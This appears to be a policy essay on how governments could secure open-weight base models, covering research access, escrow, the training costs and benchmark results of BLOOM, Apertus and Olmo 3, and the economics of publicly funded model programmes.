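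Companies have a practical reason to hesitate to offer internal states through an API. Solaiman and colleagues note that attackers can use an API to steal information about the model behind it, and internal states reveal far more than answers do. A company could limit how much each researcher extracts and block anyone who abuses the service, but strict limits would also prevent researchers from training sparse autoencoders, which requires internal states from huge amounts of text.

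A secure facility would allow more. Statistical offices already let approved economists analyse confidential tax and census records on isolated computers, and staff check the results before releasing them. An AI version could let researchers fine-tune or modify the model inside the facility and take out only measurements. For a model the size of Kimi K3, ten H200 GPUs would hold the weights at 4 bits and cost about $320,000 at the price Solaiman and colleagues give. Full fine-tuning would need about 159 GPUs, or $5 million, before counting servers, electricity and staff.

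Both arrangements depend on the company's goodwill unless a contract sets the terms. The company could end access or ask to approve papers before publication, and once it deletes a model, nobody can repeat the work. A government might also ask the company to exclude foreign researchers, as the United States briefly did with Anthropic in June 2026. Any agreement should therefore specify the model version and the length of access, and guarantee the right to publish unfavourable results.

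### Paying or obliging companies to release

Public money can buy openness most easily before a model exists.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Grants or computing time with release conditions | Done |
| Release of older models by a company's own choice | Done |
| Compulsory release of retired models | Proposal |
| Escrow of weights | Proposal for leading models |
| Purchase of a research licence by a government | Proposal, though companies have bought licences from each other |

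In 2024 the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge gave four companies 8 million GPU-hours on public supercomputers. The organisers expected the winners to release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or to publish their research findings. One winner, the Latvian company Tilde, released a 30-billion-parameter model in 2025. The American grant to Ai2 also supports open models. But a company could meet the European condition by publishing a paper, without releasing a model. A better condition would require companies to release the base version by a set date, in a size that four GPUs can run.

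Grants have little influence on the largest companies. Meta, for example, is unlikely to publish its best model for a few million dollars. Conditional funding is more likely to keep non-profits and smaller companies releasing open-weight models.

Some companies already release models once they have something better to sell. xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, about a year after launch, and Meta did much the same with Muse Spark Open after about two months. A promise to release every model after 12 months would cap the lag, which would otherwise be unlimited after a halt. Releasing models only when they are retired would be much less useful for new research. OpenAI is retiring GPT-4 after 43 months, and releasing it then would mainly let people repeat the many studies that used it.

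The online essay *AI model history is being lost* argues for keeping retired closed models for their historical value, and cites a 2024 proposal by Johnson and Obradovich to change how companies deprecate AI systems. A legal duty to keep them could resemble the rules that require publishers to deposit books in a national library. Companies would object that old weights still reveal trade secrets. The risk of misuse is a weaker objection if better models are already free to download, but the government would still need to test the old model first.

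Escrow would make a company's promise to release a model's weights harder to break. The company would deposit the weights with a trusted third party, which would publish them on a fixed date or after an agreed event such as bankruptcy or the model's retirement. Software buyers commonly use such arrangements for source code. If Meta had deposited finished weights for Behemoth in escrow, it could not simply have changed its mind about releasing them. The holder would need strong security, and the contract would have to stop creditors from claiming the weights if the company failed. Few leading companies would sign without something in return, so a government would probably have to make escrow a condition of subsidies or public contracts.

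A government could also buy a licence that lets its universities use a model privately. Microsoft had a licence for GPT-3. In a much larger deal in 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to technology from the coding start-up Poolside, according to Jolyen's *Jensen Huang’s Resignation Raises Questions Over Nvidia’s Open AI Strategy*. A research-only licence for a year-old model should cost far less, since it would take few customers from the seller.

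The weights would be hard to keep confidential if hundreds of laboratories held copies. Meta gave the first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. The seller would therefore either charge for the risk of a leak or insist on a secure facility. If the price approached the cost of training a comparable model, the government would do better to train one, because it could then publish both the weights and the data.

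## What it takes to train a public base model, and how good the existing ones are

If a government cannot get a good model from a company on reasonable terms, it can pay researchers to train a public base model, which is a base model trained with public money or on public computers and released for others to use. Several already exist. The computing time for a good one with 32 billion parameters costs less than $3 million, but the staff probably cost several times more, and the model needs replacing within a year or two.

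### Three projects

| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2022 | September 2025 | November 2025 |
| Developer | BigScience, an international collaboration | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Ai2 |
| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion | 32 billion |
| Tokens in the main run | 366 billion | 15 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| GPU-hours in the main run | 1.08 million | About 6 million | About 980,000 |
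| Support | French grant of supercomputer time | Swiss grant of supercomputer time | Ai2's own money, with public and Nvidia support from 2025 |

The GPU-hours are not directly comparable, because BLOOM ran on Nvidia's older A100 chips.

*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that began with a grant of time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. More than 1,200 people registered to take part, and hundreds of them contributed directly. The training run took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs.

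BLOOM had only about two training tokens per parameter, compared with about 214 for Apertus and 172 for Olmo 3. During the run, other researchers published new scaling laws which implied that a model of BLOOM's size needed much more text. BigScience had almost no new text left, so it could add only 25 billion repeated tokens. By the 6ND rule, the computation used for BLOOM could have trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. Meta made the same mistake with OPT-175B, which was almost the same size as BLOOM and used a similar amount of computation.

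Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus, which also has a version with 8 billion parameters. About 40% of the training text is in languages other than English.

Ai2 has maintained its line of models longer than the other two projects have. *OLMo* (2024) introduced the first generation as a tool for the scientific study of language models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the second, with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 and soon followed it with Olmo 3.1 Think, an improved version of its reasoning model. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation awarded $75 million to a five-year project, led by Ai2, to build open models for science. Nvidia added $77 million, largely in computers and software.

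### Data and rights

A company that keeps its training data secret also hides any legal problems with that data. A public developer that wants a fully open model has to disclose its training data, so it must decide which data it can publicly defend using.

The Swiss team used only openly available text and followed robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell automated programs to stay away. Most developers check this file, if at all, when they collect a page. According to *Apertus*, the team also applied the January 2025 settings to older copies of the web, so if an owner had objected in 2024, the team removed their pages even from a copy made in 2015. The team then filtered out personal information and toxic text, and kept only computer code with permissive licences.

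The team also changed the training objective to stop the model from reciting its sources. In ordinary pretraining, the model learns from its error on every token. The Swiss team used a method called the Goldfish loss, which skips some of them:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Gᵢ is 0 for about one token in 50 and 1 for the rest, and |G| is the number of tokens for which Gᵢ is 1. A fixed rule determines whether to skip each token based on the 50 tokens before it. When a passage repeats, the rule skips the same tokens, so the model never learns to predict them and departs from the text when reproducing the passage.

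To test this, the team put passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, into the training text up to 128 times each. The models reproduced them no better than passages that were not in the training text. The method failed for 22 of 10,672 test passages, all from well-known works that are unlikely to cause copyright trouble, including Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. These works appear on the web in many slightly different layouts. A different line break changes the preceding tokens, so the rule skips different tokens in each copy and the model eventually trains on all of them.

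Ai2 started from 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and chose a mix of about 6 trillion. It converted millions of academic PDFs to plain text, partly because a model needs long documents to learn to work with long inputs. Ai2 publishes the training text, including a 150-billion-token sample for groups that cannot handle the whole set. The Swiss team publishes the code for rebuilding its data. Publishing code is legally safer, but others can rebuild the data only while the original sources are still online.

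### Trial runs

A public project can usually do only one full-size run, so it tests its choices on small models first. The Swiss team tried each major change on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. One such run takes about 625 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier, or about three days on eight GPUs. The two most useful changes were a newer training algorithm and a different activation function, the step that lets each layer do more than multiply and add. With all the successful changes combined, a 3-billion-parameter model did as well as a standard design while training on 30% to 40% fewer tokens.

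The team then trained its design on the same text, in the same order, as the first part of OLMo 2's training. Its 7-billion-parameter model matched OLMo 2's with 30% fewer tokens. If the saving held for the 70-billion-parameter model, which nobody has tested, the design saved about 2.6 million GPU-hours, enough for thousands of trial runs.

Small trial models are hard to evaluate because they often do no better than guessing. A model that picks the right answer to a four-choice question 25% of the time gives the same score whether the training data was good or bad. Ettinger and colleagues got round this by measuring how likely the model thought the correct answer was:

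bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

The score falls as the model gives more probability to the right answer, even if it still chooses the wrong one. Ai2 could therefore compare datasets using models with at most 1 billion parameters, trained on at most 100 billion tokens, with about 1,800 times less computation than the 32-billion-parameter run.

Trial runs can still miss problems that appear only at full size. BigScience did most of its design tests on models with 1.3 billion parameters, and later research found that models above about 6.7 billion behave differently internally. Before the final run, BigScience also tested a model with 104 billion parameters, and training repeatedly broke down beyond recovery. The developers suspected the 16-bit number format, which could not hold very large values, so they used one that could for the final run. A project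 that skipped this expensive test might have lost its main run.

### The main run

Most of the work during the main run is keeping thousands of GPUs busy. BigScience lost one or two GPUs a week out of 384. It kept 32 spare GPUs ready and saved the model every three hours. The Swiss team used up to 4,096 GPUs and expected a failure every few hours. It chose how often to save with the Young/Daly formula, which gives the best interval as approximately

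√(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

The team chose to save its progress every 250 training steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed, to balance the time spent saving against the work lost in each crash.

Before that, the Swiss team and the supercomputing centre did a good deal of work on the machine itself. Slow file storage and a fault in Nvidia's driver software slowed training unpredictably, and another fault in the operating system crashed whole nodes. Jean Zay and Alps, the Swiss machine, are both shared scientific computers, and Alps had never run a job this large for so long. Some of this work will not need repeating for the next model trained on Alps.

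The Swiss team also tried to save time by switching part of the calculation to 8-bit numbers. Training ran about 26% faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the model suddenly got much worse. The team went back to an earlier copy and continued at 16 bits. If the team had to repeat all 300 billion tokens, it lost about 90,000 GPU-hours. That is 1.5% of the main run, but more than a group with eight GPUs gets in a year.

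A more serious problem with the 70-billion-parameter Apertus may have gone uncorrected. Developers lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, at the end of training, and this usually produces a clear improvement. It did for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus but not for the larger model. The team mainly attributes this to having set the larger model's learning rate too low from the start. It did not have time to test more values at full size, and a second attempt would have taken another 6 million GPU-hours.

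### Post-training, release and upkeep

Many researchers mainly need the base model, but a public project that wants people to use its model as an assistant also has to do post-training. In post-training, the existing projects rely on companies.

The Swiss team scored candidate answers to ordinary questions with a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For controversial questions, it wrote a charter of 11 principles based on Swiss constitutional values and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rate from 1 to 9 how well each answer followed them. The final score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gave each one, which the team could read because it had the weights. Apertus's tokenizer is also adapted from one of Mistral's. If companies stopped releasing weights, the Swiss team could keep using its copies of these models, but it would be training later versions of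 Apertus on scores from increasingly outdated models.

Apertus's public developers also surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter's principles, which a foreign company would have little reason to do. On average, 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. The sample was small, and few people would object to principles such as accuracy and preventing harm, so the survey gives little guidance on how Apertus should handle a question on which the Swiss disagree.

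Post-training also requires repeated runs to find good settings. Ai2 ran the first stage of Olmo 3's post-training with four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. It then spent about five days on reinforcement learning and lost at least one of them to technical faults. After the release, it continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think.

Evaluation takes longer for a public model meant to serve many languages. The Swiss team tested Apertus in 94 languages but could not check its safety in all the languages it was trained on. The team also chose not to make the model resist deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards, because anyone with the weights can remove those safeguards. Instead, it set up a public page where users can report bad answers. Maintaining the model means reading those reports, fixing the software when other programs change,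 and eventually training the next version.

The Swiss team does not have to train the next version from scratch. Its learning-rate schedule does not require a fixed end point, so the team could extend the run from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. It can resume training from a checkpoint on newer text in the same way. This would update the model's knowledge but not its design, and the team also wants to add step-by-step reasoning and images, which need more work.

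### The full cost

Ai2 has published the clearest account of what a public-style model costs in computing time. Ettinger and colleagues report that 56 days passed between the start of training Olmo 3 32B and the evaluation of its reasoning version, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $2.75 million. Their timings allow a rough breakdown:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
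|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining run | 977,000 | $1.95 million |
| Later pretraining on selected and longer texts | 61,000 | $0.12 million |
| Post-training, including repeated runs | 221,000 | $0.44 million |
| The half of the cluster that pretraining did not use for the first 9.5 days | 117,000 | $0.23 million |
| Total | 1,376,000 | $2.75 million |

Olmo 3.1 Think added about $230,000. The total includes restarts after crashes, but not salaries, the years of work on earlier OLMo models, or the development of the training recipe. Ai2 developed the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the larger one.

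Salaries are probably the largest cost. The paper has more than 60 authors and marks about 30 as core contributors. If 30 people worked on the model for a year and each cost $300,000 including overheads, they would cost $9 million in total, more than three times the computing cost. The Swiss model, Apertus, relied heavily on university researchers, who cost less. But it still took a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors, who could have been doing other research.

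A government also has to pay for successors, because scientists soon move on to newer models. Suppose a programme releases one 32-billion-parameter model a year, spends as much computing time on trial and failed runs as on the final model, and employs 30 people:

| Item | Cost per year | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Final models | $2.75 million | $14 million |
| Trial and failed runs (assumed equal to the final model) | $2.75 million | $14 million |
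| Staff (assumed 30 people) | $9 million | $45 million |
| Total | $14.5 million | $73 million |

The final models account for less than a fifth of the total. The estimate for trial runs is the weakest, since none of the three projects has published a full count of its experiments. The NSF and Nvidia grant comes to about $30 million a year, twice this estimate, though it also pays for models that work with images and scientific data. Europe's OpenEuroLLM project, which began in February 2025, has a budget of €37.4 million, about €20.6 million of it from the EU.

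Computing would be a larger share of the cost for a larger model. At the same price per GPU-hour, the 6 million GPU-hours of Apertus's main run would cost $12 million. The Swiss team says this GPU-hour count excludes failures, downtime and early problems with speed. It estimates that a well-prepared team could train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, which is 8.8 million GPU-hours, or $17.7 million. Switzerland already owned the machine, so it did not pay this as a cloud bill. The GPU modules would use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $500,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a country with a suitable supercomputer, the main drawback of the run is therefore that other research has to wait.

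### Time on a public machine

ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a government wanted to do a run of that size on a machine like Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. The time needed is

time = operations / (number of GPUs × useful operations per second per GPU)

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, this gives 2 × 10²⁵ / (5,448 × 4 × 10¹⁴), or about 9.2 million seconds (106 days).

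The speed is realistic for a well-run job on a medium-sized cluster. Ettinger and colleagues reached 41% of the H100's theoretical maximum with their 32-billion-parameter model, or about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU. *Apertus* describes a run on Alps, which uses the same chips as Isambard-AI, so it is a better guide to a job that fills a large public machine. With 4,096 GPUs, each one processed 723 tokens a second, which took about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Adding more GPUs slows each one down because they spend more time exchanging results. If the 90-day estimate for a well-prepared run is right, the average speed including interruptions is only about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU.

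| Training run | Operations | Days at 4 × 10¹⁴ a second | Days at the Swiss average of 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the largest Chinese runs | 2 × 10²⁵ | 106 | 201 |
| Apertus 70B | 6.74 × 10²⁴ | 36 | 68 |
| 32 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 1.15 × 10²⁴ | 6 | 12 |

The largest run would therefore take 3.5 to 6.5 months, or 29% to 55% of Isambard-AI's capacity for a year. Both times assume that every GPU works on this job without a break. The Swiss team never used more than about 38% of the GPUs in Alps. With the same share of Isambard-AI, the largest run would take nine months at the higher speed and about a year and a half at the lower one, by which time the model would be dated.

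The sum also leaves out trial runs, post-training and evaluation. The largest Chinese models are mostly mixtures of experts, which tend to use GPUs less efficiently than dense models such as Apertus and Olmo. Even if a government used as much computation as the Chinese models required, its model would not necessarily be as good.

A 32-billion-parameter model would be much easier to fit into Isambard-AI's schedule. Ai2's whole 56-day project, including post-training and the half of the cluster that pretraining did not use at first, would occupy the machine for ten and a half days, or 3% of a year. Doubling that to allow for trial runs would still leave 94% of the year for other work. A run the size of the largest Chinese ones would take at least 14 million GPU-hours, enough for about 2 million fine-tuning runs like the one in the worked example.

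### How the models compare with commercial ones

Ai2 compared its base model with others of similar size. The first row is an average over several math tests, and the second is an average over several programming tests. MMLU Pro is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Ai2 did not use it until it had finished the model.

| | Olmo 3 32B | Apertus 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 70B |
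|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 39.7 | 64.7 | 63.2 | 62.0 |
| Programming | 39.7 | 23.3 | 48.3 | 41.6 | 36.3 |
| Science questions | 74.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| MMLU Pro | 49.7 | 39.6 | 61.1 | 53.1 | 50.4 |

Olmo 3 is close to the company models in mathematics and ahead of the much larger Llama in programming, but clearly behind Qwen2.5 in science. Qwen2.5 also came out 14 months before Olmo 3. Another fully open model, K2-V2 70B from MBZUAI's LLM360 project, scored 72.9 in mathematics, higher than any model in the table.

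The gap is smaller after post-training. Olmo 3.1 Think solved 78.1% of the AIME 2025 competition problems, compared with 70.9% for Qwen3 32B, which Alibaba released about eight months earlier. Qwen3 scored higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (67.3 to 57.5), and on a programming test (90.2 to 83.3). Ai2 trained its model on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used. Alibaba never released the base version of Qwen3 32B, so a researcher who wants to study how a reasoning model of this quality developed from its base model has to use something like Olmo.

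Ai2 ran these tests itself, and developers tend to describe their own models generously. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* called OLMo 2 competitive with Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In tests Ai2 published a year later, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 49.2 on the MATH problems and Qwen2.5 scored 80.2. Some of that gap may exist because Qwen had memorised MATH problems, but Qwen also led by more than seven points on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Olmo 3.1 Think reached 96.2 on MATH from a base model trained on slightly less text than OLMo 2, so most of the progress between the two came from better data and post-training.

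Apertus is further behind. Against Llama 3.3 70B, the Swiss team's own tests of the versions trained to follow instructions gave these results:

| | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.6 | 87.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 30.8 | 60.3 |
| Average on tests of cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 69.6 |

Apertus had not been trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a step that usually makes models better at mathematics and programming. It did better than Llama at translating to and from Romansh, a Swiss national language with few speakers.

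Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about as many tokens as Apertus, with the same number of parameters, so a lack of computing power does not explain the gap. The two base models scored almost the same on tests of general language understanding, but on tests of factual knowledge, many of them in languages other than English, Llama averaged 66.7 and Apertus 58.9. The Swiss team's strict rules on data are unlikely to be the cause, because the 8-billion-parameter Apertus followed the same rules and beat the Llama of that size by 56.9 to 53.2. Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama's score rose by more than 13 points and Apertus's by only two. This fits the team's suspicion that it set the larger model's learning rate too low. If so, the team lacked experience with large runs more than it lacked computing power or data, and a second attempt could be much better.

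All the commercial models in these comparisons are now old. Alibaba has since released the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 and Qwen4-35B-A3B.

### National models and company weights

Many countries have trained smaller models. The Swiss team tested several of them alongside its own 8-billion-parameter model. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Guessing every answer on MMLU would give a score of about 25%.

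| Model | Origin | MMLU | GSM8K | Cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Switzerland | 60.9 | 62.9 | 58.6 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | European consortium | 65.3 | 75.5 | 57.0 |
| EuroLLM 9B | European consortium | 58.4 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Salamandra 7B | Spain | 52.4 | 22.7 | 52.8 |
| Teuken 7B | Germany | 49.0 | 38.1 | 49.7 |
| Minerva 7B | Italy | 30.7 | 13.6 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 72.4 | 84.5 | 58.2 |
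| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba | 79.1 | 89.5 | 60.4 |

None of the European models comes close to Qwen3 8B in mathematics, and Minerva scores little better than chance on MMLU. The European models do relatively well on tests of cultural knowledge, where Apertus slightly beats Llama, but Qwen is still ahead. A national model therefore does not automatically do better on local questions than a good commercial one. The Swiss team that built Apertus wrote one of the cultural tests, which is about Switzerland.

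EuroLLM and Salamandra had different sources of funding. A group of European universities and companies trained EuroLLM with EU support on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Salamandra on the same machine as part of Spain's national language programme. Both teams started from random weights, as did the developers of BLOOM, Apertus, OLMo, Teuken and Minerva.

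Other public projects start with a company's weights, as Meditron did with Llama 2. In Japan, the Swallow project has adapted several generations of Llama to Japanese, while the LLM-jp project, led by the National Institute of Informatics, has trained models from scratch. Adapting a company's model is far cheaper and often gives better results, but teams that do this need new company weights to keep up, so they would suffer like other researchers if companies stopped releasing them.

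South Korea's government is running a competition in which companies build a national model with public computing time and data, but can't rely on other companies' weights. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, partly because Naver's model processed images using weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Such a strict rule makes more sense if the aim is to have a team that can train a model without outside help than if the aim is to get the best model for the money.

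### Use by researchers

Researchers use public models far less than commercial ones. Ai2's models have far fewer downloads than Qwen, and no public model is among the eight families in Dunivin's table of papers from 2026. This is partly because a group that wants the highest score has little reason to choose a model that lags behind Qwen, and partly because switching from the default model takes extra work.

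Downloads understate how useful the public models are, because researchers often use them for comparisons that no commercial model allows. Shao and colleagues used OLMo 2 to show that random rewards did not help every model the way they helped Qwen. The Swiss team could compare its design with OLMo 2's on identical text only because Ai2 had published all its data. The saving of up to 2.6 million GPU-hours came partly from tests like this.

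Ai2 has also built a version of Olmo 3 for studying whether gains from reinforcement learning come from the rewards or from memorised test questions. To make this model, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using only problems that didn't overlap with any of the pretraining text. If the model improves, researchers can largely rule out leaked problems as the cause. They can't do this with Qwen, because its pretraining data isn't public.

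Mozilla presents Apertus as an example of a country owning its own model, alongside speech models that a Māori broadcaster built for its community. The main scientific attraction of Apertus is its coverage of 1,811 languages, many of which commercial developers ignore. A linguist who works on Romansh, or on an African language with little text online, may well prefer it to a model that solves more competition mathematics, but a chemist who needs a strong model to fine-tune would probably still choose Qwen.

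## Whether governments should train their own base models

Companies currently give away better base models than any government has paid for. A government's own model would therefore be most valuable if companies stopped releasing weights, so training one is partly insurance against that. Campaigners in the United States and Europe want governments to start training them now. Critics expect governments to produce weak models that nobody uses.

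### When training pays

Suppose a public training programme costs C a year, and its model is worth B a year to researchers even while companies keep releasing theirs. In a year when releases have halted, the model also prevents a further loss of D. If p is the chance that a halt is in force in a given year, the expected benefit is B + pD. Training pays when this is more than C, which means

p > (C − B) / D

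With the invented figures C = 100, B = 40 and D = 300, the break-even chance is 60/300, or 20%. The table also uses invented figures and changes one term at a time.

| C | B | D | Training pays if the chance of a halt is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 300 | 20% |
| 150 | 40 | 300 | 37% |
| 100 | 10 | 300 | 30% |
| 100 | 80 | 300 | 7% |
| 100 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| 100 | 40 | 600 | 10% |

If B is at least as large as C, the programme pays for itself even without a halt. If D is smaller than C − B, the programme does not pay for itself even if a halt is certain.

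The 20% is the chance that a halt is in force, not the chance that one begins. Suppose a halt is equally likely to begin in each year of a five-year programme and lasts until the end. A yearly chance of a little over 7% then produces the 20% average, as the chance of being in a halt rises from 7% in the first year to about 31% in the fifth.

None of the four terms is well measured. Cost is the best known, but it depends on the aim. Releasing one 32-billion-parameter model a year would cost $14.5 million by the earlier estimate, while a laboratory with 10,000 leading GPUs would spend about $175 million a year on computing alone, at $2 per GPU-hour. Estimates differ widely even for a finished model. The main run for Apertus cost $12 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, assume commercial rates of $6 to $10 and estimate $36 million to $100 million,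 where the upper figure includes experiments.

The value in ordinary years is harder to estimate because researchers could use a free company model instead. A paper that uses Apertus adds to B only if Qwen would have worked less well for the researchers, and nobody has counted how often that is true.

The loss avoided, D, depends on how long a halt lasts. Public models trail company ones, so researchers would at first do better with the Qwen weights they had already downloaded. If public models are a year behind and keep improving at the same pace, the newest one would not beat the last company release until a year into the halt. D is therefore close to zero at first and grows later, so the formula overstates the value of insurance against a short halt. Good archives and access agreements would reduce D further.

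The chance that companies will stop releasing open weights is mostly guesswork. In 2026 China drafted export controls but promised automatic licences for open releases, the US government considered a ban but decided against it, and Meta stopped releasing weights and then resumed. In November 2025 the ATOM Project, a campaign for open models built in the United States, listed 13 American organisations that had released such models or planned to. With that many developers, a complete halt is unlikely. A partial halt is easier to imagine, for example if companies stopped publishing base versions or only the Chinese releases ended.

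### The case for starting now

Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* set out the case for the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) campaign in August 2025. It starts from the point that researchers develop new methods on models they can download, and that the best of those models were Chinese. American groups were using Qwen for most of their reinforcement learning research without fully knowing how Alibaba had trained it. The campaign therefore wants American models with open data, code and checkpoints, in sizes that run on anything from a phone to a large server.

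The campaign also wants funding concentrated in large laboratories. A developer needs to run many experiments alongside each large training run, which the campaign says requires at least 10,000 leading GPUs. Splitting that computing power among many small projects would leave none of them able to build a leading model, so the campaign considers the National AI Research Resource, which widens access to computers and data, useful but insufficient. The campaign first asked for at least one laboratory of this size, and its website later asked for several. Lambert, who started the campaign, estimates that access to 10,000 such GPUs would cost at least $100 million, according to Slashdot. Companies, philanthropists and government agencies would share the cost.

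The research argument is good, but it supports a smaller programme than the campaign wants. OLMo 2 helped show that random rewards did not work on every model, although it was well behind the frontier at the time. It was useful because it came from a different developer and had open data. The campaign needs frontier models for its other aims of winning users back from Chinese models and securing American supply chains. Some of its supporters, including the head of Ai2 and a research director at Nvidia, also have an interest in the outcome.

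Advocates of "public AI" make a broader economic and political case. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) argues that using a model does not use it up, and that its benefits spread to people who never pay for it. Markets usually supply too little of such goods. Sanders and Schneier want governments to provide public models at cost, like a utility, to counter the power of large companies. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI as a Democratic Countermodel to Private Dominance* proposes supporting both large "capstone" models and smaller specialised ones, and maintaining them over the long term.

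The economic argument for governments training their own base models applies best to what companies rarely publish, such as training data, intermediate checkpoints and records of failed experiments. It is weaker for the weights themselves as long as several companies release good ones for free. If those companies stopped, the argument would apply to weights too.

### The case for leaving it to companies

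Many critics think governments should pay for using AI instead of training it. An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that a model's origin matters less if a country can run it locally, and that the countries that gain most from a technology are often not the ones that invented it. According to TechRadar's *Countries building national LLMs for AI sovereignty are doomed, analyst says*, Boston Consulting Group expects most national models to fail and prefers South Korea's vouchers, which help ordinary businesses adopt AI.

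The argument for funding access to existing models instead of training new ones is probably right for an economy as a whole. It is less convincing for research, because a voucher buys access to a model but doesn't let a scientist see what the model was trained on. The argument also assumes that someone will keep releasing models that a country can run locally. Competition among suppliers has ensured that so far, though much of the supply comes from companies under one government.

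Governments could also make releases more dependable without training their own models. The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade with American AI companies, which want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Any company that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models passed independent risk tests. Scheduled releases would be more useful to a laboratory than occasional ones, since doctoral students could plan their work around them.

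Such a deal would cost the public very little. But each model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without revealing the company's secrets. The Manhattan Institute concedes that only a narrow range of models would meet all three conditions. A company could also decline the protection and keep its models closed. To help researchers, the deal would need to cover small base models, which most businesses would not ask for.

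### Keeping a trained team

As a middle course, a government could keep a team that trains a model every year or so, about one generation behind the best. If companies stopped releasing weights, the team could expand its work immediately. A government with no team would first have to hire one, collect and clean trillions of tokens of text, and learn how its supercomputer behaves in a run lasting months. Even the Swiss team, which had experienced researchers, seems to have set the learning rate of its largest model too low. A new team starting in a hurry would probably make more such mistakes.

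Hardware may also be hard to get at short notice. *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, notes that Switzerland was lucky to have bought its chips before the United States restricted their export.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, make an economic case for something similar. They expect most of the gains from AI to go to businesses that use it well, provided that competition keeps models cheap. They therefore argue that a group of medium-sized countries should fund a shared open-weight model one or two tiers behind the frontier. A modest payment now would protect these countries if the leading ones ration access or one company comes to dominate. In their example, a Chinese open-weight model costs $1.15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 costs $25. A reader objected that if competition is already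 this fierce, Europe has little reason to pay to join it. The objection is fair about prices, but it does not address the risk that companies might stop releasing open models.

Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* calls government-trained base models an "always-on fallback". Its author joined the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a national "BritGPT" was not a good use of public money, but the author now sees a case for one. The essay compares AI with steelmaking in South Korea, which the WorldBank advised against in 1969. By 1981 the Bank was calling a Korean company the most efficient steel producer in the world. The comparison shows that experts can underestimate what a country could learn to do. But a steel mill produces for decades, while a model is out of date within a year or two, and one success is little evidence of how often such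 investments fail.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) assumes that the best AI systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and that the United States will not be a reliable supplier. He concludes that a country needs its own frontier model and that anything less is "sovereignty theatre". He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, more than half of it for about 3 million chips and the data centres to hold them. He also says that readers may take the essay either as a plan or as proof that the idea would never work. His objection to anything less than a frontier model is serious for a defence ministry but has little force for research, because a linguist or an interpretability group can learn a lot from a model that gives nobody a military advantage.

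By the break-even formula, a small programme can be worth funding even if a large one is not. Suppose the full programme has the invented figures used above, while a team with a smaller model costs 50, is worth 30 in ordinary years and avoids a loss of 200 in a halt. The small programme is worth funding if the chance of a halt is above (50 − 30)/200, or 10%. Expanding to the full programme costs another 50 and adds 10 in ordinary years and 100 in a halt, so the expansion is worth funding only if the chance is above (50 − 10)/100, or 40%. Between 10% and 40%, the government should fund only the small programme. The true figures could be very different, but the first part of a programme probably buys more protection per dollar than the rest, because it preserves the skills and data that take longest to replace.

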